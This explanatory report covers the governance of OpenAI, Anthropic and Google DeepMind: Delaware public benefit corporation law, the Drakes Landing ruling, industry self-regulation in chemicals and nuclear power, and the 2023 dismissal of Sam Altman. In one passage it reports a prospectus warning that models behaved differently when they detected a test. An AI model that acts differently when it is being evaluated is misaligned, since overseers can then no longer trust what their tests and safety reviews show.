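# Voluntary and binding governance of AI companies with public-benefit missions

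## What voluntary and binding governance mean for a company with a public mission

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the world. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company. All three say they do this work for the benefit of humanity, and they also answer to investors who expect a profit.

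Corporate governance covers the rules and offices that determine what a company does when its aims conflict. These include who sits on the board, what the directors owe and to whom, and which promises someone can enforce. Voluntary governance consists of rules that a company sets for itself or promises to follow, but that no outside party can enforce. Binding governance consists of rules that an outside party, such as a court or regulator, can enforce against the company.

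### The missions and what they cost

Here, a company's mission means the public purpose in its charter or founding documents. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the company's mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", where artificial general intelligence (AGI) means autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Google DeepMind's web page *Finding humour in AI* gives its mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". The three statements are nearly the same, but they differ in legal standing. Anthropic's purpose is in its certificate of incorporation, the charter that a company files with the state,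 whereas Google DeepMind's is a statement on its website.

Building these systems takes a great deal of capital. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. According to an account it published when it wanted to change its structure (OpenAI, 2024), it received $137 million in cash donations, and by 2019 its leaders thought they would need about $10 billion. That estimate was far too low. In March 2026 the company closed a single funding round of $122 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), and Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, cited a report that it had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centers. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut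 after record IPO* (2026).

Commercial pressure can conflict with the mission. A company that holds back a model for more safety work earns nothing from it, still has to pay for chips, and may lose customers to a competitor in the meantime. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared the legal structures of the three companies and concluded that all of them "ultimately move to the beat of the market".

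OpenAI argues in its Charter, a statement of principles on its website, that a laboratory has to be at the cutting edge to have any influence over how AGI turns out, which makes capital a means to the mission. Gadinis (2026) points out that Anthropic's biggest customers are firms such as banks, insurers and drugmakers, and that it sells them trust and predictability. Caution may therefore be profitable. That seems plausible, but the argument applies only when caution makes money, and a mission needs outside protection mainly when caution loses money.

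### Ordinary corporations, charities and the form in between

How much protection a public mission gets depends first on the company's legal form. In an ordinary for-profit corporation such as Alphabet, directors work for the stockholders. They may treat employees, customers and the public well, so long as this serves the stockholders in the long run. If directors breach their duties, stockholders can sue, often through a derivative suit, which a stockholder brings on the company's behalf. Delaware, whose law governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, sets no minimum holding for derivative suits in ordinary corporations, so a single share can be enough, according to a teaching text on Open Casebook. But a stockholder who thought an ordinary corporation had betrayed a public mission would have to reframe the complaint as one about stockholder value.

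A charity has no stockholders. OpenAI's first certificate of incorporation, reproduced in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, says the organization is "not organized for the private gain of any person" and that its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purpose. A charity may make money, but it may not pay the surplus to the people who run it. Lawyers call this the nondistribution constraint. *Public Benefit and Private Profit* (2025), a law review article, recounts OpenAI's position that it could not achieve its purpose under even a weakened version of this constraint.

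The directors of a charity owe their duties to its purpose. Since the beneficiaries may be the whole public, someone has to sue on their behalf, normally the state attorney general in the United States. While OpenAI was planning to restructure, Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* pointed out that the attorneys general of Delaware and California could sue the nonprofit to make it run the business in line with its mission. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* warned both officials that the change would weaken their power to protect the public. Elon Musk, an early donor, went to court over whether a donor can sue as well.

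The public benefit corporation (PBC) falls between voluntary and binding governance. It is a for-profit company with stockholders and dividends, but its directors must weigh other interests besides profit. Delaware has allowed the form since 2013, and *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, a note by the law firm Weil, counts nearly two dozen PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to. Anthropic is a PBC. OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group PBC, has been one since October 2025 and is controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation.

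### The Delaware statute

Under Section 362 of Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a public benefit corporation (PBC) must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. The law allows a wide range of benefits, including artistic, religious, medical and technological ones.

Section 365(a) contains the central duty. The directors must manage the company in a way that balances three things:

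- the stockholders' financial interests
- the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects
- the public benefit that the certificate names

The statute sets no weights or minimums for the interests directors must balance. A board may therefore choose profit over purpose, as Tech Policy Press observed, even if a nonprofit appointed its directors. OpenAI slightly overstates the duty when it writes that a PBC "is required to advance its stated mission", which is a firmer requirement than balancing. Anthropic's prospectus describes the duty as balancing, as the statute does.

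Section 365(b) then protects the directors in two ways. They owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. And the law deems them to have met their duties to the company and its stockholders whenever a balancing decision was informed, was disinterested (the directors had no conflicting stake in it), and was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Many companies also have a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages unless they acted disloyally or in bad faith. Under Section 365(c), a failure to balance counts as neither if there was no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise.

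Section 366 also requires the company to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must include the company's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about its progress, and an assessment of how well it met the objectives. The board chooses both the objectives and the standards. No outside party has to certify the statement, and the company doesn't have to make it public unless its certificate or bylaws require this.

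### A first ruling: Drakes Landing

Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, first ruled on the duties of PBC directors on July 29, 2026. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook's ruling (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, concerned a dispute among investors in MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. MPower had run short of cash in January 2025. Two funds that already held nearly $109 million of its debt offered $20 million more, on terms that let them convert the debt into shares and raise their stake from about a quarter of the company to nearly 85%. A committee of three independent directors approved a deal on similar terms. Holders of more than half the stock had asked for a vote but never got one, and investors with nearly 30% sued.

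The opinion compares directors of ordinary corporations with directors of PBCs. In an ordinary corporation, the stockholders' interest "must always, within legal limits, be the end", and directors may serve other interests only as a means to it. When such a board sells control, a line of cases beginning with *Revlon* (1986) requires it to seek the best price reasonably available. Cook held that a duty to pursue price alone cannot bind PBC directors, because the statute requires them to balance competing interests. He left open whether judges should still examine the sale of a PBC more closely than its everyday decisions.

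The investors lost on Section 365(b). They conceded that the committee was disinterested. To show that it was uninformed, they had to allege facts about all three interests, but their complaint dealt only with the search for a better price. Cook treated the last condition as the old test for corporate waste, under which a company would "literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave". The investors could not meet that test because MPower had received cash that it badly needed.

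Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, three partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the case promises boards "significant protection and flexibility". (The firm's name is also on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus.) They are probably right, and the protection applies whether a board favors its mission or profit. Nobody in *Drakes Landing* complained that MPower had neglected its students. If a stockholder had, the same three conditions would presumably have applied, and a board that informs itself properly and then chooses profit can meet them. Before the ruling, a speaker on a Lawfare podcast remarked that no one had ever held a PBC to account for its balancing, and the ruling did not change that.

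### Who owns enough to sue

The investors in MPower at least owned enough shares to sue. Under Section 367, plaintiffs can sue to enforce the balancing requirement only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, so the 2% rule applies. At the $852 billion valuation of its March 2026 round, 2% was about $17 billion. Nvidia and SoftBank each invested $30 billion in that round and would meet the threshold on that investment alone. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, but $35 billion of it was conditional, and the other $15 billion would not have met the threshold by itself. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that Deutscher reported in November 2026, the threshold would be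 $25 billion.

Anthropic is now publicly listed, so shareholders can sue over its mission if they hold 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. It sold its shares at $83 each, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Two percent of that would be $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies, or about 24,100 shares at the offering price. OpenAI plans to list in 2027. If it does, the stake needed to sue over its mission will drop from billions of dollars to $2 million, even if it changes none of its own rules.

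A rich person or a foundation that cared about the mission could afford that. Most stockholders have little reason to sue, because their complaint would be that the company favored them too much. The people the mission is supposed to serve cannot sue over the balance unless they own enough stock. An attorney general cannot sue over it either, as the Lawfare speaker noted, but can still act against a charity that controls a PBC.

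### From statement to statute

A legal duty can exist and still be very hard for anyone to enforce, so "voluntary" and "binding" work better as two ends of a scale than as separate categories.

| Kind of rule | Who can compel the company to keep it | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public statement | Usually nobody, unless it misled customers or investors | The company, at will |
| Internal policy | Usually nobody outside | The company's managers or board |
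| Charter clause | Stockholders, within the limits of corporate law | The board and the stockholders with the necessary votes |
| Contract | The other party | Both parties together |
| Agreement with an attorney general | The attorney general | The company and the attorney general together |
| Statute | Whoever the statute empowers to enforce it | The legislature |

A rule's wording doesn't reliably show where it belongs in the table. OpenAI's Charter, which is a public statement rather than a corporate charter, says, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest, but humanity could not enforce this one, and Section 365(b) rules out any such duty for the directors of a PBC. A plainly worded clause in a certificate of incorporation can have more legal effect. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California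 AG* (2025) records a provision in OpenAI Group PBC's certificate that requires the board to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. On those questions, the board must put the mission first instead of balancing it against other interests. Because the company signed the MOU, the Attorney General can cite its promise if the clause is removed.

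Binding rules do not always favor the mission, either. Amazon's contract, for example, makes the $35 billion it held back payable only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone, which rewards speed.

Rules can be compared by who writes them, who checks whether the company complies, who can compel it to comply, and who can change them. For the PBC duty, the Delaware legislature wrote the balancing test, but each company defines its own public benefit. The board checks its own compliance and reports to stockholders. Stockholders with large enough holdings can sue to enforce the duty. The legislature can amend the test, and the company can amend its public benefit with a stockholder vote.

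Checking compliance is easy to overlook because a company can write good rules, intend to follow them, and still not know when it has broken them. Gadinis thinks well of Anthropic's rule-making but finds the company most vulnerable on checking, because Anthropic warns in its own prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test and that its monitoring does not cover all of its deployments.

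OpenAI has reworded its mission more than once. The original goal was to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) followed the text through the nonprofit's yearly tax filings and found that the 2024 version had shrunk to one sentence that did not mention safety. Gioino (2026), writing in Fortune, reported concern that the company would now give safety less weight. OpenAI had said that it reworded the mission in 2019 "to serve the same goal".

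## The arguments for and against self-regulation, and the record in chemicals and nuclear power

In industry self-regulation, firms agree on a common code of conduct, usually through a trade association, and rely mainly on one another rather than the state to enforce it. US nuclear power companies have regulated themselves this way since 1979 and chemical makers since 1989, so researchers have had time to study the results.

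### The case for self-regulation

Companies usually know their technology better than officials do. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which investigated the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, observed that few people have the expertise to oversee such complex operations and that governments often cannot match the salaries industry pays them. Companies can also act without waiting for a legislature. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) reports that many people favor self-regulation of AI as "a flexible and immediate mechanism".

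Private rules can later become public ones. McAllister, a legal scholar, lists adopting private standards as one way governments can harness private regulation. The US Department of the Interior did this for oil drilling by turning recommended practices of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, into formal regulations.

A voluntary code can also apply where no single law does. The chemical industry's program, Responsible Care, operates in 53 countries. When Congress left a gap in the supervision of global investment banks, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried to fill it in 2004 with a voluntary program.

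Some scholars think such codes can work even without formal penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) sets out their reasons. Chief executives whose companies lag behind may feel embarrassed in front of their peers. Managers may come to accept the code's values. Companies can also learn from one another how to cut pollution cheaply.

### The case against it

Critics reply that the experts who write the rules also profit from weak ones. The American Petroleum Institute both sets the oil industry's standards and lobbies for the industry. One industry representative told the oil spill commission that the institute's safety standards had come to represent the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could reach easily. Because the Interior Department relied on those standards, federal regulation became weak too.

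Outsiders also find it hard to tell which companies follow a voluntary code. King and Lenox describe how a common code can become a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. This gives bad companies a reason to join, a problem economists call adverse selection. Members can also adopt the code on paper without following it, which is a form of moral hazard.

A company can weaken or withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examined the voluntary commitments of leading AI laboratories, including those made at the White House in 2023. It found that the laboratories revised their commitments unilaterally and reported on their own compliance without outside verification. The same objection applies to the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves.

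A pledge may also delay a law. US electric utilities that opposed regulation of toxic coal ash offered a voluntary plan for managing it, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) backed away from regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. Political opposition had already stalled regulation, so it is hard to know whether the EPA would have acted without the plan. Also in 2008, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission ended its voluntary program for banks and called it "fundamentally flawed". *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) passes on a similar warning that companies may use talk of AI ethics to avoid regulation.

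### Why a careful company can lose to a careless one

Competition makes these problems worse. Suppose two companies, A and B, sell similar products, and each must choose whether to be careful or careless. Being careful takes time and money. A careless company takes customers from a careful rival, but it also makes accidents more likely, and an accident hurts both companies because the public blames the whole industry. The table gives A's profit in millions of dollars, using invented figures. The same figures apply to B with the roles reversed.

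| What the companies do | No outside check | Expected fine of 3 for carelessness | Trusted inspection that shifts 3 in profit to the careful company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both are careful | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A is careless, B is careful | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| A is careful, B is careless | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Both are careless | 4 | 1 | 4 |

With no outside check, A does better by being careless whatever B does. It earns 8 instead of 6 if B is careful, and 4 instead of 2 if B is careless. The same is true for B, so both are careless and earn 4, although they would each have earned 6 if both had been careful. Promising to be careful does not change these payoffs.

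A penalty can change A's incentives. Carelessness is worth an extra 2 to A in either case, so a fine has to cost A more than 2 on average to make care the better choice. A fine of 30 with a 10% chance of detection costs 3 on average, which is enough. If the chance of detection is 5%, the same fine costs only 1.5 on average, and A stays careless. A large fine therefore achieves little if nobody is likely to discover the breach.

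An inspection can work without a fine if customers, insurers or lenders trust the result and act on it. In the last column, they move 3 in profit from a careless company to a careful one. Being careful then earns A 6 rather than 5 if B is careful, and 5 rather than 4 if B is careless. If nobody believes the inspector, or nobody acts on the findings, the figures return to those in the first column.

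Many companies would choose to be careful if they could be sure their rivals would be too. *Policing pollution*, the Criminology Research Council's study of the chemical industry, notes that the majority's voluntary compliance may depend on forcing a minority of free riders to follow the code.

The example assumes that accidents cost the companies money. If most of the harm fell on other people, both companies might earn the most when both were careless, and they would have no financial reason to agree on strict rules. King and Lenox see a version of this problem in the chemical industry, which began to regulate itself because its reputation was suffering. A trade association can protect its industry's reputation by changing public opinion, even if the pollution continues.

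### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Canadian industry launched Responsible Care in 1985, and the US trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made it a condition of membership in 1989.

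The US program had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what procedures companies should have, but not how much they should reduce their pollution. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled one for failing to follow the program. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law, which limits agreements among competitors, was part of the reason for this approach.

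King and Lenox tested the program using the EPA's Toxic Release Inventory, to which US factories must report their emissions. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996 and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, then measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

The companies that joined tended to be larger and better known than those that did not, and to pollute more for their line of business. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, but this was a weak test because it relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. They concluded that the program had probably not sped up its members'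 improvement, but were more cautious about saying that the program had slowed it. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully point to progress that they might have made without the program.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) more directly addressed the fact that companies choose whether to join. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, and looked for influences on membership that should not affect pollution at a given plant. In a working version of the paper, they give the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead the company to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the program too. But that pressure would not directly change how much the Louisiana plant pollutes. The method assumes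 that Dow does not transfer cleaner technology from one plant to the other.

"Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?" (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so the increase equaled roughly four years of progress. An earlier working-paper version, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution relative to plant size, found no difference on average in most of its tests and an increase of 7–9% in several. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that the program reduced pollution on average.

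The results for accidents were much better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. An accident can wreck a company's own plant and halt production, whereas people nearby bear much of the harm from routine pollution. That may explain why the same code worked for accidents but not for pollution.

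The industry responded to the criticism by tightening the program. An industry representative said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the industry had replaced the old codes with "a modernized management system". From 2005, members also needed third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

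These findings give reason to doubt that outside audits are enough, though they do not prove that certification had no effect. An auditor can confirm that a company has a sound management system without showing that it pollutes less. A bad report also has to have consequences for the company, as in the example of the two companies.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission recommended strict regulation, but also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mostly of nuclear company executives. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of the change that followed, Rees judged it a surprising success. The title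 refers to the risk that an accident at one company would turn the public against all of them.

The oil spill commission studied INPO as a possible model for drilling and described how it worked around 2010. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long loans from nuclear companies, and a third were employees of other companies who joined for that inspection only. They spent two weeks at the plant and several more on preparation and review. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and avoided checklists, which INPO thought would encourage people to tick boxes.

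INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all conference guests, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

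The grades also affected insurance costs. The companies insured their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they owned jointly and which charged less for sites with top grades. No company ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and might have lost its coverage.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them, stood behind both. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and more letters. The plant closed only when the NRC ordered it to shut down. When the company proposed a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

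INPO still works in much the same way. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO has 22 members and a budget of about $110 million, and it now gives the insurer copies of its inspection reports. If it learns that a company has broken federal rules, it must make sure someone tells the NRC. INPO wrote the part of the report that describes its work.

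Nuclear plants have become safer since the 1980s. They have far fewer emergency shutdowns, and the oil spill commission reported a sixfold fall in the rate of radiation accidents. It is harder to say how much of this INPO caused, because the NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when almost every company in an industry joins a program at once, researchers have no outsiders to compare them with.

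The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants too leniently, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. INPO keeps its grades secret so that plant staff will speak frankly, but this prevents the public from checking the grades. The NRC can also hesitate to act. SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* recounts how NRC inspectors prepared an emergency order in 2001 to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but senior officials held off, partly to protect the plant's finances. Workers later found that corrosion had made a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel.

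### When self-regulation works, and how far AI fits

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King names three features of effective programs: pressure from activists or a threat of government regulation, clear and impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for revising the rules. Nuclear power had all three. King and Lenox note that it also involved fewer companies than Responsible Care, and that government regulation reduced competition among them. A nuclear company that spent more on safety was therefore less likely to lose customers to a rival that spent less.

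The AI industry resembles nuclear power in that a few companies build the most capable models, and a disaster at one could damage them all. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls such an event "an AI Three Mile Island". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that researchers who study domestic safety rules are fairly optimistic about adapting the nuclear industry's rules for AI.

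But AI companies compete much harder. Trout describes a race for market share in which the companies' survival is at stake. In the two-company example, this would raise the reward for carelessness, and the penalty would have to rise with it. An insurer like the one behind INPO could help, but Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks one is unlikely to emerge unless the government requires AI companies to buy coverage.

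AI companies would also be harder to inspect than nuclear plants. INPO inspects a limited number of fixed sites with a few well-understood designs, and it can count emergency shutdowns and measure radiation doses. The oil spill commission doubted that INPO's model would transfer unchanged even to drilling, where technology varied more and companies feared revealing secrets to competitors. AI companies release new models every few months and have no equally settled ways to measure safety. An inspector on loan from OpenAI would also learn valuable secrets at Anthropic.

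Hiring inspectors permanently would only partly solve this. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, supports private oversight but warns that experts from AI companies may still have a financial stake in those companies. He suggests making these experts sell their holdings and limiting the share of staff from the industry.

The biggest difference between nuclear power and AI is who can act on a bad inspection. *Beyond Training* (2026) defines AI self-regulation as a system without an independent body to certify compliance, although it accepts that the industry could create one. But even a good inspector would need someone able to stop a company that ignored the findings, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* concluded in April 2026 that no institution could compel a leading AI laboratory to change,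 delay or withdraw a model's release.

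## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later he had his job back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Nobody seriously disputed the board's legal power to dismiss him, so the episode is a good test of how effective that power is when staff and investors oppose its use.

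### A charity in charge of a business

OpenAI was solely a nonprofit from 2015 until 2019, when it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control to raise more money than donors would give. OpenAI called it a "capped-profit" company because investors and employees could share in its profits only up to a fixed limit, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment.

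The charity's board governed both organizations. OpenAI told investors that the board's principal beneficiary was humanity and advised them to view their investment in the spirit of a donation. Most directors were independent and held no equity in OpenAI.

Investors had more influence than this suggests. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In a 2019 email among them, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap on investors' returns was "larger than 90% of public companies" and doubted that it was "terribly constraining". Microsoft had by then supplied 85% of the investors' money, which gave it an effective veto over major decisions such as a merger or a change of structure. However, it had no seat on the board, and the board could dismiss the chief executive without consulting it.

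### The five days

By the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, according to his October 2025 testimony (part of which is in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). The removal became feasible only after several directors left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. When the independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to them, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions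 if he learned of them.

On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed the dismissal. They told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. Murati warned Microsoft on Friday, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. OpenAI (2023) publicly announced that Altman was dismissed because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours.

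Altman later testified that the directors would not tell him more than this either. Lopatto and Field (2026) report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that he warned the directors that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and that they replied it was too late to stop.

By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary to employ Altman and his colleagues. That weekend the directors also spoke to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the merger but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. He did not know which side had proposed it. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

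On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the equity they had not yet earned.

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed. He testified in 2026 that he had changed sides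 to keep the company from being destroyed.

The employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. It is impossible to say how many signed for that reason and how many out of loyalty to Altman or fear for the company.

On Tuesday Altman negotiated his return while texting Microsoft's executives about who should sit on the new board. GeekWire later reported that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had given a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who once ran Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he had objected to her and another candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also said that Altman had started the discussion and that OpenAI's board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions.

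That night OpenAI announced Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter's board, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman stayed off the board for the time being. Microsoft soon received a nonvoting seat.

### What the review and the testimony established

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between the previous board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the previous board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's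 conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board.

The review had a weakness from the start because Altman had proposed the three members of the new board and planned for Taylor to handle the investigation into Altman's dismissal. That doesn't show that Taylor was biased, and Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence. But OpenAI released only a summary of the review, so outsiders could not check its conclusions against the evidence. Shivon Zilis, a former director who now works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, complained at the trial that the public had never learned what really happened.

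More evidence emerged in the spring of 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause for the dismissal. Altman denied being dishonest. Murati said that he had at times deceived her and others, but that her concerns were "completely management related".

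Most of this supports WilmerHale's account. It also weakens a popular explanation from 2023, when the New York Times reported that Sutskever thought Altman was releasing products too quickly. Sutskever's memo was mainly about lying and Altman's treatment of his executives.

The dispute was also partly about safety. One part of the memo accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether the model GPT-4 Turbo needed an internal safety review. Sutskever conceded in his deposition that he knew of this only second-hand and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. Even so, a board that cannot trust what its chief executive says about safety reviews has a safety problem, whether or not any particular product is dangerous. McCauley made a similar point at the trial, saying that the nonprofit structure relied on OpenAI's leaders to keep the board informed, according to Piedmont Exedra.

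The testimony also showed that Murati, who had publicly sided with the staff, had supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. Toner testified that Murati's concerns had helped the board reach its decision. The staff letter criticized the directors for replacing Murati as interim chief executive, but Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reports that, according to Toner, Murati had been unwilling to serve unless the board could "legitimize" the dismissal. Toner thought that Murati could have done this herself by telling her colleagues what she had told the board, but that she was waiting to see which side would prevail and did not realize that her own position would influence the outcome.

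### Why the board could not use its power

The directors depended on the people they were supposed to supervise for information. Toner and McCauley learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, its most important product. Altman responded that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, though he acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release. The detailed evidence against him that the directors eventually received came largely from one executive, and they did little to test it.

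The directors also failed to explain their decision. On Sunday they said Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but gave no examples. Nadella said he never got a specific reason. Even Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* argued that "their silence doomed them". Employees had to choose between the four directors and a leader they knew, without being told what he had done.

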